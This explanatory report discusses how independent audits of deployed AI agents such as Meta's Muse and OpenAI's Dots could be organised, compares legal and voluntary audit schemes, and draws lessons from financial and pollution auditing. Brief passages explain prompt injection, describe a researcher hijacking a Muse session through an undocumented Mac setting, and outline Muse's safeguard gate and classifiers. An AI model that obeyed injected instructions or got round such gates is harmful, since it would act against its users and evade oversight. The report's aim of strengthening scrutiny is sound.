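# Independent audits of AI agents in use: how an audit office could work and how it would check safety and privacy disclosures

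## What it means to audit an AI agent already in use

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment service, over many steps and with little supervision. The companies that sell agents supply most of what the public knows about how safe the agents are, what they will do without asking, and where the data they read ends up. In an audit, a party independent of the company checks its public statements, or disclosures, against set criteria and reports a conclusion, much as an accounting firm does with a company's yearly accounts.

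A person usually decides whether to act on a chatbot's answer, but an agent can act on its own mistakes, for example by sending the wrong email. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it should not have. Someone then has to establish what happened, whether it broke the company's policy, and who or what was responsible. Nian, Yuan and colleagues judge that nobody could answer these questions with confidence for most agents in use today. Checks before release cannot answer them either, because inspecting code and settings shows only what an agent could do. To establish what it did, an auditor needs evidence from the running agent.

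### Dots and Muse

Meta's Muse, a consumer product released on 8 September 2026, shows how far AI agents have spread. It browses the web, sends email and books travel for its user. Through connectors, which are links to other services, it can reach an inbox, a Facebook or Instagram account, a car or a home. Six weeks after the release, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investment analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse. A quarter of them used it daily, mostly for shopping, and the average purchase was more than $200. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta had to ask its payment processor, Stripe, to raise credit limits in the first week.

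The number of people who set up an agent is a looser measure than the number who use it. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data from some weeks after the launch, which showed that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way each week. All of these figures come from Meta. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) cites an outside estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower of 2.5 million downloads in the first 13 days, but that estimate doesn't cover use.

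OpenAI first released its rival product, Dots, on 29 September to subscribers on its $100-a-month plan. On 2 December it extended access to the $20 plan and, for the first time, to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Dots can browse, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). They also act unprompted. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent notices that a television bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, reads the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The agents can sign in to websites through a password manager, and subscribers in the United States can complete purchases inside ChatGPT with a feature called Wallet, which asks for their approval (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

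Forlini gives no user count for Dots, so its reach is harder to judge than Muse's. But many people will have it without having sought it out. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that Dots became available by default on 18 November on ChatGPT's plan for large organisations, unless an administrator opted out.

### The parts of a deployed agent

A deployed agent, the product a customer uses, combines a model with the software, memory, filters and permissions around it. The model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. If a user asks the agent to move a flight to the following day, the model receives the request along with standing instructions from the company, and responds by requesting a tool, such as a search of the inbox for the booking. Ordinary software around the model, known as the harness, runs the search and returns the result. The model then picks the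 next step, and the loop repeats until the job is done or something stops it. The agent also draws on its memory, which holds notes on the user's habits and earlier tasks. Filters inspect what goes into the model and what comes out. Permissions determine which actions the agent can take on its own and which need the user's approval.

*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes Meta's own version, which its engineers designed on the assumption that the model will sometimes fail. Each user's Muse has a separate virtual computer in the cloud. The harness, the user's files and the tools run inside an isolated compartment of that computer, and the security services run outside it. A separate set of models and classifiers checks traffic to and from the main model for threats such as prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content the agent reads are meant to make it act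 against its user. The agent never sees real passwords. Everything it sends out passes through a gate called the Sentinel, which Meta states the agent cannot override.

A test of the model alone can therefore overstate or understate the risk. A model that obeys a hidden instruction in a laboratory test might do no harm in Muse if the Sentinel blocks the resulting action. Conversely, within two weeks of the launch, the security researcher Patrick Wardle found a flaw that had nothing to do with the model and that no test of the model would have revealed. Muse's Mac app contained an undocumented setting. Malicious software already running on the user's computer could change it, capture the token that controls the agent, and take the agent over. Columbus reports that Wardle used a hijacked session to obtain the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona. Meta removed the setting within a day.

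*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of drawing a conclusion about a whole system from one of its components.

The parts also change at different speeds. In November, OpenAI began routing some Dots tasks to GPT-6.1 Terra, which needs less computing power than GPT-6 Astra, and it released two more models in the middle of that month. A careful test of Dots from October would describe an agent that, by December, did part of its work with a different model. This is called configuration drift, and it can make an audit's conclusion out of date even if nobody made an error. Muse can also write new connectors for services that Meta never covered, so two customers who started with identical agents may have rather different ones a month later.

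The model still matters. Brundage and colleagues would begin with the company that develops it and examine the whole organisation, including systems used only internally. They also want checks on particular deployments, but argue that an audit of a firm building on another company's model is fully credible only if that model has been audited too. OpenAI and Meta each train the model and build the product around it, so for Dots and Muse a single auditee (the company under audit) holds all the evidence. If the seller rents its model from a supplier, the auditor would have to state how much of the conclusion depends on trusting that supplier.

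### How an audit differs from its neighbours

People use "audit" loosely for almost any scrutiny of an AI system. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system whether or not anyone has made a claim about it. OpenAI's LifeVal is an evaluation that scores agents on errands such as booking a class, ordering groceries or unsubscribing from email lists. A company can produce these scores alone, and OpenAI has used LifeVal to compare what its models cost to run on such tasks.

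An audit of an agent in use begins with a claim the company has published, such as Meta's statement about the Sentinel. An auditor would first define what counts as overriding the gate, then try to override it in the version customers use, and finally report whether the statement holds. Evaluations may supply part of the evidence. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered this form of audit after a public consultation. Its *Independent Evaluations* (2024) sets two tests for an audit that only checks claims: whether the system suits its purpose, and whether its processes, controls and performance are as claimed. One organisation told the agency that auditors who might be liable for false assurance should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. This is easier with a claim about a gate than with a claim that an agent is "safe".

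Certification attests that a company or product conforms to a published standard. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate under it. Such a certificate is evidence of orderly procedures, but it does not show whether a particular agent deletes a user's emails as its maker promised.

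Companies also monitor their own services. Muse uses classifiers to do this automatically. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that trained staff review accounts and conversations flagged by its systems, including the surrounding exchange and patterns over time. Internal monitoring has much better access because it runs all the time and covers real users, but the company chooses what to look for and whom to tell.

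A government investigation usually starts from a suspected breach of law, and the investigators can compel answers and impose penalties. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data through ChatGPT while the authority investigated possible violations of privacy law. An audit can run on a fixed timetable without any suspicion of wrongdoing. It can also conclude that everything was as stated, a finding that investigators rarely set out to publish.

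Auditors in other industries classify audits by who does them. In a first-party audit, a company examines itself. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier, as when a bank's security team reviews Dots before letting staff use it. A third-party audit is done by someone who is neither seller nor buyer, and only this kind meets the definition of an audit given at the start. In 2024, NTIA found first-party audits more mature than independent ones and a natural starting point for them, because insiders have ready access to the relevant material. It also thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, since companies may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would.

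Bug bounties share some features of an audit. Meta pays outsiders up to $300,000 for reports of security flaws in Muse, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. These outsiders are independent, but they look for individual flaws and don't have to assess whether Meta's description of Muse is accurate.

### Those who rely on the report

An audit involves three parties: the auditee, the auditor, and the people who rely on the report. An audit office, which may be public, private or mixed, appoints or directs the auditor, or does the audit itself. The people who rely on the report include users, employers, insurers, investors and lawmakers, as well as people who never chose the agent, such as anyone whose messages are in a user's inbox.

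Months of daily use are not enough for one person to test an agent. If an agent leaks a private detail in one task out of every 10,000, someone who gives it one task a day would wait 27 years, on average, to encounter a leak, and might well not recognise it. If a quarter of Muse's 10 million users gave it one task a day, the same fault would occur about 250 times daily. Users cannot check some other claims at all, such as whether a company has deleted a file from its servers.

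Professional buyers are only somewhat better equipped. Columbus found that corporate security teams had no central view of what Muse could reach on their employees' accounts. Brundage and colleagues think more openness from the companies would help only up to a point. Some details should stay confidential because criminals could use them to get round the safeguards, and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. Published test results seldom give the exact test conditions or reveal whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. Brundage and colleagues also argue that if buyers cannot tell true safety claims from empty ones, a careless company can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less on safeguards.

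### Company accounts and flight recorders

Two older practices, financial audits and flight recorders, offer models for this work, and they solve different problems. A listed company publishes accounts every year, and an outside accounting firm tests a sample of the records behind them. The firm then gives its opinion on whether the accounts are free of material error, meaning error large enough to mislead the people who rely on them. This happens whether or not anything has gone wrong. An airliner's flight recorder only stores instrument readings, in a case built to survive a crash, and investigators use them after an accident, often to answer questions that nobody had thought to ask beforehand. Writers on AI have taken up both ideas, sometimes calling both auditing. Brundage and colleagues use the word mainly for checking claims and practices, while Nian and colleagues define it as reconstructing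 behaviour from trustworthy evidence. There is reason to want both for an agent that spends money for millions of people. A yearly opinion on Muse's safeguards would not explain why one customer's agent bought the wrong ticket. Explaining that would take a record of the purchase, but even a perfect record would not show whether Meta's general description of Muse was true.

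## Choosing who runs the audits

Illinois, California and Virginia passed laws on AI audits in 2026, but none requires an audit of an agent such as Muse or Dots as customers use it. The Illinois law concerns catastrophes involving the largest models. California's two laws set up a register and standards for auditors, and Virginia's law orders a study. A government that wanted regular audits of agents would have to extend one of these schemes or start its own.

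Audits of AI agents could follow five broad designs. The company can hire an auditor of its choice, or one from a list of registered or licensed firms. An insurer can require an audit certificate before it will cover the company. A public office can do the audits with its own staff, or a public body can leave them to private firms and inspect those firms' work. The designs differ in who appoints and pays the auditor, what the auditor can insist on seeing, who reads the report, and who can punish a company that fails.

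### An auditor hired by the company

The loosest version of this design is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, to set up four layers of control. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as monitoring of the models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from the other three. The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it morally binding, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

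The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the signatories agreed with the administration's AI task force that each would hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) notes in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. As Mascellino describes them, none of the four layers includes publication, so a Muse user might never learn what Meta's auditor found.

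Illinois made a similar arrangement compulsory in July 2026. California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for large AI developers, but neither required a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires one from 1 January 2028 for developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but cannot make payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience of working with specialists in frontier model safety, but needs no licence.

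SB 315 entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, though the company may require the auditor to read them on company premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also explain the redactions as far as it safely can. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Yet the Act entitles the attorney general only to a redacted report, even on request, so the redacted material would presumably emerge only in a lawsuit.

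The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lets companies choose their evaluators. Signing the code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate these models, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. They also agree to give outside evaluators free access for further testing after release. OpenAI signed in 2025. Meta declined, but the Act still binds it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

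### Private auditors with a public licence

In the arrangements above, the company judges whether its auditor is competent. A register or licence gives the state a say. California's SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups to set standards for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that verify claims about AI systems under a public scheme. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered firms from offering audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is a campaign group that advised lawmakers on these measures. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that the bill became law on 9 September 2026.

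The register may get little use at first. A California State Assembly analysis of a 2025 version of AB 1405 defines a "covered audit" as one that another state statute requires, and California does not yet require frontier developers to have a yearly audit as Illinois does, although it has arranged to vet auditors. In Virginia, which is further behind, HB 797 instructs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme for IVOs, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027.

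The most detailed licensing scheme is in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives. It has two tiers. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would hire an auditor, much as in Illinois, to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending, would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework was good enough. A company could pass the compliance audit by following a weak framework, and only the IVO could object to the framework itself.

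The bill would give an IVO access to staff and systems as well as documents, whereas SB 315 mentions only materials, and this difference could matter in practice. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said.

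An IVO would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. It would have seven days to file a supplement if it determined that a model change had invalidated an earlier finding. None of the other schemes deals so directly with configuration drift. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs and could order extra assessments at any time. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the company had failed to act. However, injured people could sue an IVO over a catastrophe only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

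The bill would fine companies that broke the rules up to $1 million a day for each violation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that it would also stop states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk audits, and names SB 315 as one of the bill's targets. States could still regulate how companies deploy and use AI, so a state audit of agents might still be allowed.

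An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have given the licensing job to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act had its first reading on 23 July and went to two House committees. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. The bill will lapse when the current session ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed parts of the bill in September, the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment.

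### Certification backed by insurance

An insurer that covers losses caused by an agent has its own reason to find out how the agent behaves. In the 1890s, American fire insurers helped fund the body that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment for fire risk. AIUC-1, a private certificate for AI agents, also links certification to insurance. A company that fails the assessment may pay more for cover or get none, and business customers may refuse to buy an agent that nobody will insure.

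This design needs no legislation, so it can start quickly. But an insurer loses money only when someone makes a claim. If an agent leaks private details and the victims never trace the leak to it, the insurer pays nothing and has little reason to look for the fault. A company with Meta's resources can also cover most of its own losses and go without the certificate.

### A public office

Governments can protect an auditor from the people it examines, as they do with national audit offices. The head of the UK's National Audit Office serves a single ten-year term, has a legal right to see the records of the bodies the office audits, and reports to Parliament. The head of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) serves for fifteen years. Neither office can fine anyone, so both depend on legislators and ministers to act on their findings. Both were designed to examine public spending, so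 an office for AI agents would need an equivalent right to see private companies' records.

Public employees who have no legal right to demand access may see no more than a private firm would. Ministers set up the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, in 2023 without legal power to demand access, so it relies on what companies agree to provide. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because the AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's AI Safety Board bill would create another public body, but it has not become law.

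### A body that inspects the auditors

In the last design, private auditors run the audits and public staff check their quality. The United States created a body to do this kind of checking for accounting firms after the Enron scandal. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could check an IVO's findings by ordering a second assessment to reproduce them, and the GAO would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry.

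An inspectorate can be fairly small because it reads a sample of audit files instead of examining every agent. But the files contain only what the auditors thought to look for. If every audit firm tests agents with the same flawed method, an inspector who never runs a new test will find nothing wrong in the files.

The table sets out the five designs, with the accord and SB 315 on separate rows because their legal force differs. It uses the FRONTIER Act to represent licensing in general because neither California nor Virginia has settled most of these points.

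| Design | Who appoints | Who pays | Access the auditor can compel | Who sees the report | Who can punish the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-hired auditor: White House accord | The company | The company | None | A committee of the company's board | Nobody |
| Company-hired auditor: Illinois SB 315 | The company | The company | Necessary materials, under the company's security rules | The public and state officials, with redactions | State attorney general |
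| Licensed auditor: FRONTIER Act (bill) | The company, from licensed IVOs | The company | Materials, records, staff and systems | The government in full; the public with redactions | Federal attorney general, and state ones who opt in |
| Certification tied to insurance | The company or its insurer | The company | Whatever the contract allows | The company and insurer; customers if the company shares it | The insurer, through price or refusal |
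| Public office | Government or legislature | Taxpayers or an industry levy | Whatever the law grants | Usually the legislature and public, without secret details | A regulator or the office itself, if the law provides |
| Inspector of auditors | Government or legislature | Taxpayers or fees from the industry | The auditors' files | The government; the public in part | It can bar an auditor, but needs a regulator to penalise the company |

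### What these laws would miss about an agent

The Illinois General Assembly defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same test. A flaw in Muse that let the agent steal a little over $100 from each of 10 million users might qualify if a court treated the thefts as one incident. An agent sending a client list to the wrong person would not qualify, however many customers had the same problem.

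SB 315 forbids false statements only about catastrophic risk and about whether a company follows its own framework, so it does not cover a false promise to delete users' emails. The Act also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This would probably exclude the flaw that Patrick Wardle found in Muse's Mac app, even if it had caused enormous damage. The Act does not apply to a company that builds an agent on a rented model and has never trained a frontier model.

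The White House accord comes slightly closer, because it asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. An agent might do this while running an errand, so an auditor hired by Meta could include Muse in the audit, but the accord does not require Meta to request this. The EU code focuses on systemic risks from models, so it too would not cover most everyday failures.

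California's register could apply to agents more easily, since the Assembly's analysis refers to audits of an AI "system or model". Another law would still have to require the audit. Of the arrangements described here, only the insurance certificate was written specifically for agents, and it is voluntary.

### How nine other regimes divide the work

Industries that have faced the same choice can help show how much of the gap a public office should fill. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American. The regimes covered aircraft safety, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities and large online platforms, as well as cybersecurity at nuclear plants, electricity grids and government contractors.

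For each audit regime, they estimated how uncertain the risk was, how badly it could hurt outsiders, how much checking a company's claims cost, and how sensitive the information was. These estimates relied on rough measures, such as using the share of technical standards still under development to indicate uncertainty. They then ranked the regimes by how much public bodies did, from designing the audit to collecting and judging the evidence.

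Public bodies did more where these four measures were high, and where a few firms dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in every stage. With radio devices, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges those firms. There are too many devices for officials to examine each one, and the harm from a bad one is fairly small. Private firms also do most of the work of auditing company accounts.

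Nine cases cannot show that one feature causes another. Stein and colleagues also assumed that a good regime matches its auditors to the conditions of the industry, and did not measure whether any of the regimes worked. So the study is better evidence of how governments have tended to divide the work than of how they should. It covers AI models and the companies behind them, and deliberately leaves out audits of products. Applying it to a personal agent therefore goes beyond its scope, though the four criteria carry over reasonably well.

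### Applying the criteria to a personal agent

The information inside an agent is highly sensitive. To confirm that Meta deletes emails from its servers, an auditor might have to search systems that hold real people's mail. A full account of how the Sentinel, Muse's outgoing gate, makes its decisions would help thieves. These risks are reasons to give this part of the work to a public office, or to a firm that the office appoints and binds to secrecy.

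Some claims are much easier to check than others. Anyone with a subscription can create an invented customer and see whether Dots asks for approval before buying something. It is much harder to find out whether a deleted file survives in a backup, which requires the company's cooperation or a legal order.

The risks are also poorly understood. Muse and Dots were less than four months old in December 2026. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports that it is still hard to build an evaluation that measures what the assessor intended, and finds little agreement on which risks matter most.

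Some of the harm falls on outsiders, such as people who write to a Muse user. But one leaked email does much less harm than a plane crash or a nuclear plant accident. An agent probably ranks below both on this measure, even with millions of users.

These answers support dividing the work by the type of claim being checked. Private firms can test an agent from the outside under rules set by a public body, whose staff would repeat some of the tests. A public office, or specialists it appoints, should check claims that require access to the company's systems. Stein and colleagues propose a similar division for AI models. They would give public bodies a direct role in safety-critical tests that need inside access, and leave outside tests and audits of governance and security mostly to supervised private firms.

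How much auditing a public office can do itself will depend on the number of sellers. It could probably keep up with Meta, OpenAI and a few rivals, although their frequent updates would require repeated checks. If hundreds of companies sell agents built on rented models, the market will look more like the one for radio devices, and officials will have to leave much more of the auditing to private firms.

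### Speed, powers and people

The best argument for private auditors is that they can start soon. They can pay market salaries, bring in a specialist for one job and change their methods without waiting for new regulations. A public office tends to hire slowly and would compete with AI companies for the same engineers.

A public office can offer legal authority and independence from clients. A statute can let its staff copy records and question employees, and the company under audit cannot switch to another auditor. Stein and colleagues observe that a private auditor selected by the company has reason to be lenient if it wants to be hired again. Evidence from financial auditing bears on how far paying the auditor from a different source would fix this. The office could instead appoint a private firm, which would keep some of the firm's speed while taking the choice of auditor away from the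 company.

In September 2026, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, another way to get skilled people close to the evidence. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to what its own risk teams have and the right to publish, though the company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Her worry would also apply to public officials if they spent years working alongside the people they were meant to judge.

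Qualified people are scarce under any of these designs. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role on the development team, because otherwise part of the work goes unexamined. For Muse, that would mean people who understand model training, isolated cloud computers, classifiers, payments, Mac software and privacy law. Few firms are likely to have all of them.

Stein and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of staff for AI audits, as regulators in nuclear safety and life sciences do. They call the figure a rough first attempt. It excludes products, so checks on agents would require additional staff.

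The EU code and the FRONTIER Act both seem to allow for a shortage of auditors. The EU code excuses a company that has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to retain an IVO starts up to a year after the government licenses the first one with capacity for the work, and an IVO may subcontract specialised parts of an assessment. The White House accord makes no such allowance, and all six signatories are due to hire an auditor by the same day. A new audit office would do well to start with the two or three most widely used agents and with tests that need only an ordinary account, while it recruits specialists for the rest.

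## Keeping the auditor independent: lessons from financial auditing

Under most schemes for auditing AI, the audited company pays the auditor. Listed companies have paid their own financial auditors for about a century, and governments have tightened the rules several times after auditors missed large frauds.

### How a company audit works

A company's management writes the accounts, making claims such as that customers owe the company $40 million and that it has $10 million in the bank. The auditor decides how large an error must be to matter, a threshold called materiality, often starting from about 5% of yearly profit before tax. The auditor then works out where an error of that size is most likely and tests a sample of the records there. The auditor might trace 60 invoices to delivery notes and payments, write to customers to ask what they owe, and ask the bank to confirm the balance.

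The audit ends in an opinion. A clean opinion means the auditor has "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material error. An auditor who disagrees with a figure, or cannot get the evidence, can qualify the opinion or refuse to give one. In the United States, a regulator later reads the working papers from a selection of audits to check whether the evidence supported the opinion.

Even a competent auditor can miss a well-hidden fraud, but the more persistent worry is that auditors will go easy on a client for fear of losing its business.

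### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron, an American energy trader, used partnerships to keep debts out of its accounts, and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and another $27 million for consulting and other work, so a dispute over the accounts would have put both fees at risk. Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients.

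The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, moves the choice of auditor from managers to an audit committee of independent directors. It bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and the partner in charge must hand over to a colleague after five years. A firm cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief was employed by the firm and worked on the company's audit in the year before the audit began. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that registers audit firms, sets their standards, inspects their work and can punish them.

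The company still pays its auditor, however, and can keep the same firm indefinitely. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*), but Congress did not include that requirement.

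### What the inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects the six largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors mostly pick audits that look risky and add some at random. Their main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm had too little evidence for its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates that the board published in August 2026:

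| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The combined deficiency rate for the "Big Four" audit firms fell from 20% to 8% in a year. A deficiency does not necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte. Because inspectors look for risky audits, the rates also don't represent a firm's work as a whole.

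EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for its improvement. George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, is sceptical. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that chance alone would produce a drop as large as the Big Four's about once in 14,000 times. Better auditing could explain the drop, but so could a change in how inspectors chose which audits to inspect, or a more lenient regulator. Kramer suspects leniency, partly because the board dated the four reports up to nine weeks apart, which might mean some firms got findings removed. He admits this is speculation, and the law keeps the process secret.

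Recent changes at the PCAOB give some context for his suspicion. The SEC oversees the board, and under the second Trump administration it has replaced all but one of the board's members. The House voted in 2025 to abolish the board, but the Senate dropped the measure. The SEC cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million, according to CFO Dive. For 2027 the board has approved $350 million, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 28 auditing cases that the board finalised in 2025 before its chair left in July, and only five in the rest of the year.

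The board may also come to rely more on the firms it inspects. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that the board's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use audit firms' own assessments of which clients are risky. He thinks this could allow more inspections. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* describes a proposal to drop a 2024 requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control.

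Brundage and colleagues recommend a PCAOB-style "auditor of auditors" for AI. The PCAOB's recent history is a reason to give such a body a secure budget and fixed terms for its leaders, so that one administration cannot easily weaken it.

### Wirecard

Wirecard was a German payments company in the country's main share index. In June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably did not exist. The money was supposedly in Philippine bank accounts that a trustee managed. EY, the company's auditor, had approved its accounts for about a decade before it finally refused.

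Germany had professional auditing standards, an audit regulator and EU rules on independence. But the *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY had not asked the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of Wirecard's cash to confirm the balances, and had relied instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. After the newspaper reported in early 2019 on suspected fraud at Wirecard's Singapore office, Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned bets against the shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new listed clients.

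Stricter rules on fees might not have prevented this, because the auditor failed to do a basic check. An AI auditor could make the same mistake by accepting a company's own printout as proof that it had deleted a customer's files.

### The Gujarat experiment

Sarbanes-Oxley changed so many things at once, for every listed company, that nobody can say with confidence which changes worked. The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants have had to file a yearly audit since 1996. In the part of the scheme that Duflo and colleagues studied, the plant hires a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

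Under the rules, an audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. So some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the regulator, beginning in 2009, on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new system. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom the plant had to accept, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually about 10 days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The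 half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat the checks at some plants that had stayed on the old system. Auditors there had reported 93% of plants as meeting the limit for particles in smoke, with 73% of readings in a narrow band just below it. In the repeat checks, only 19% of readings fell in that band and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old-system readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

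The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

Plants in the new system also had lower pollution readings, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about six months after the last audits. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

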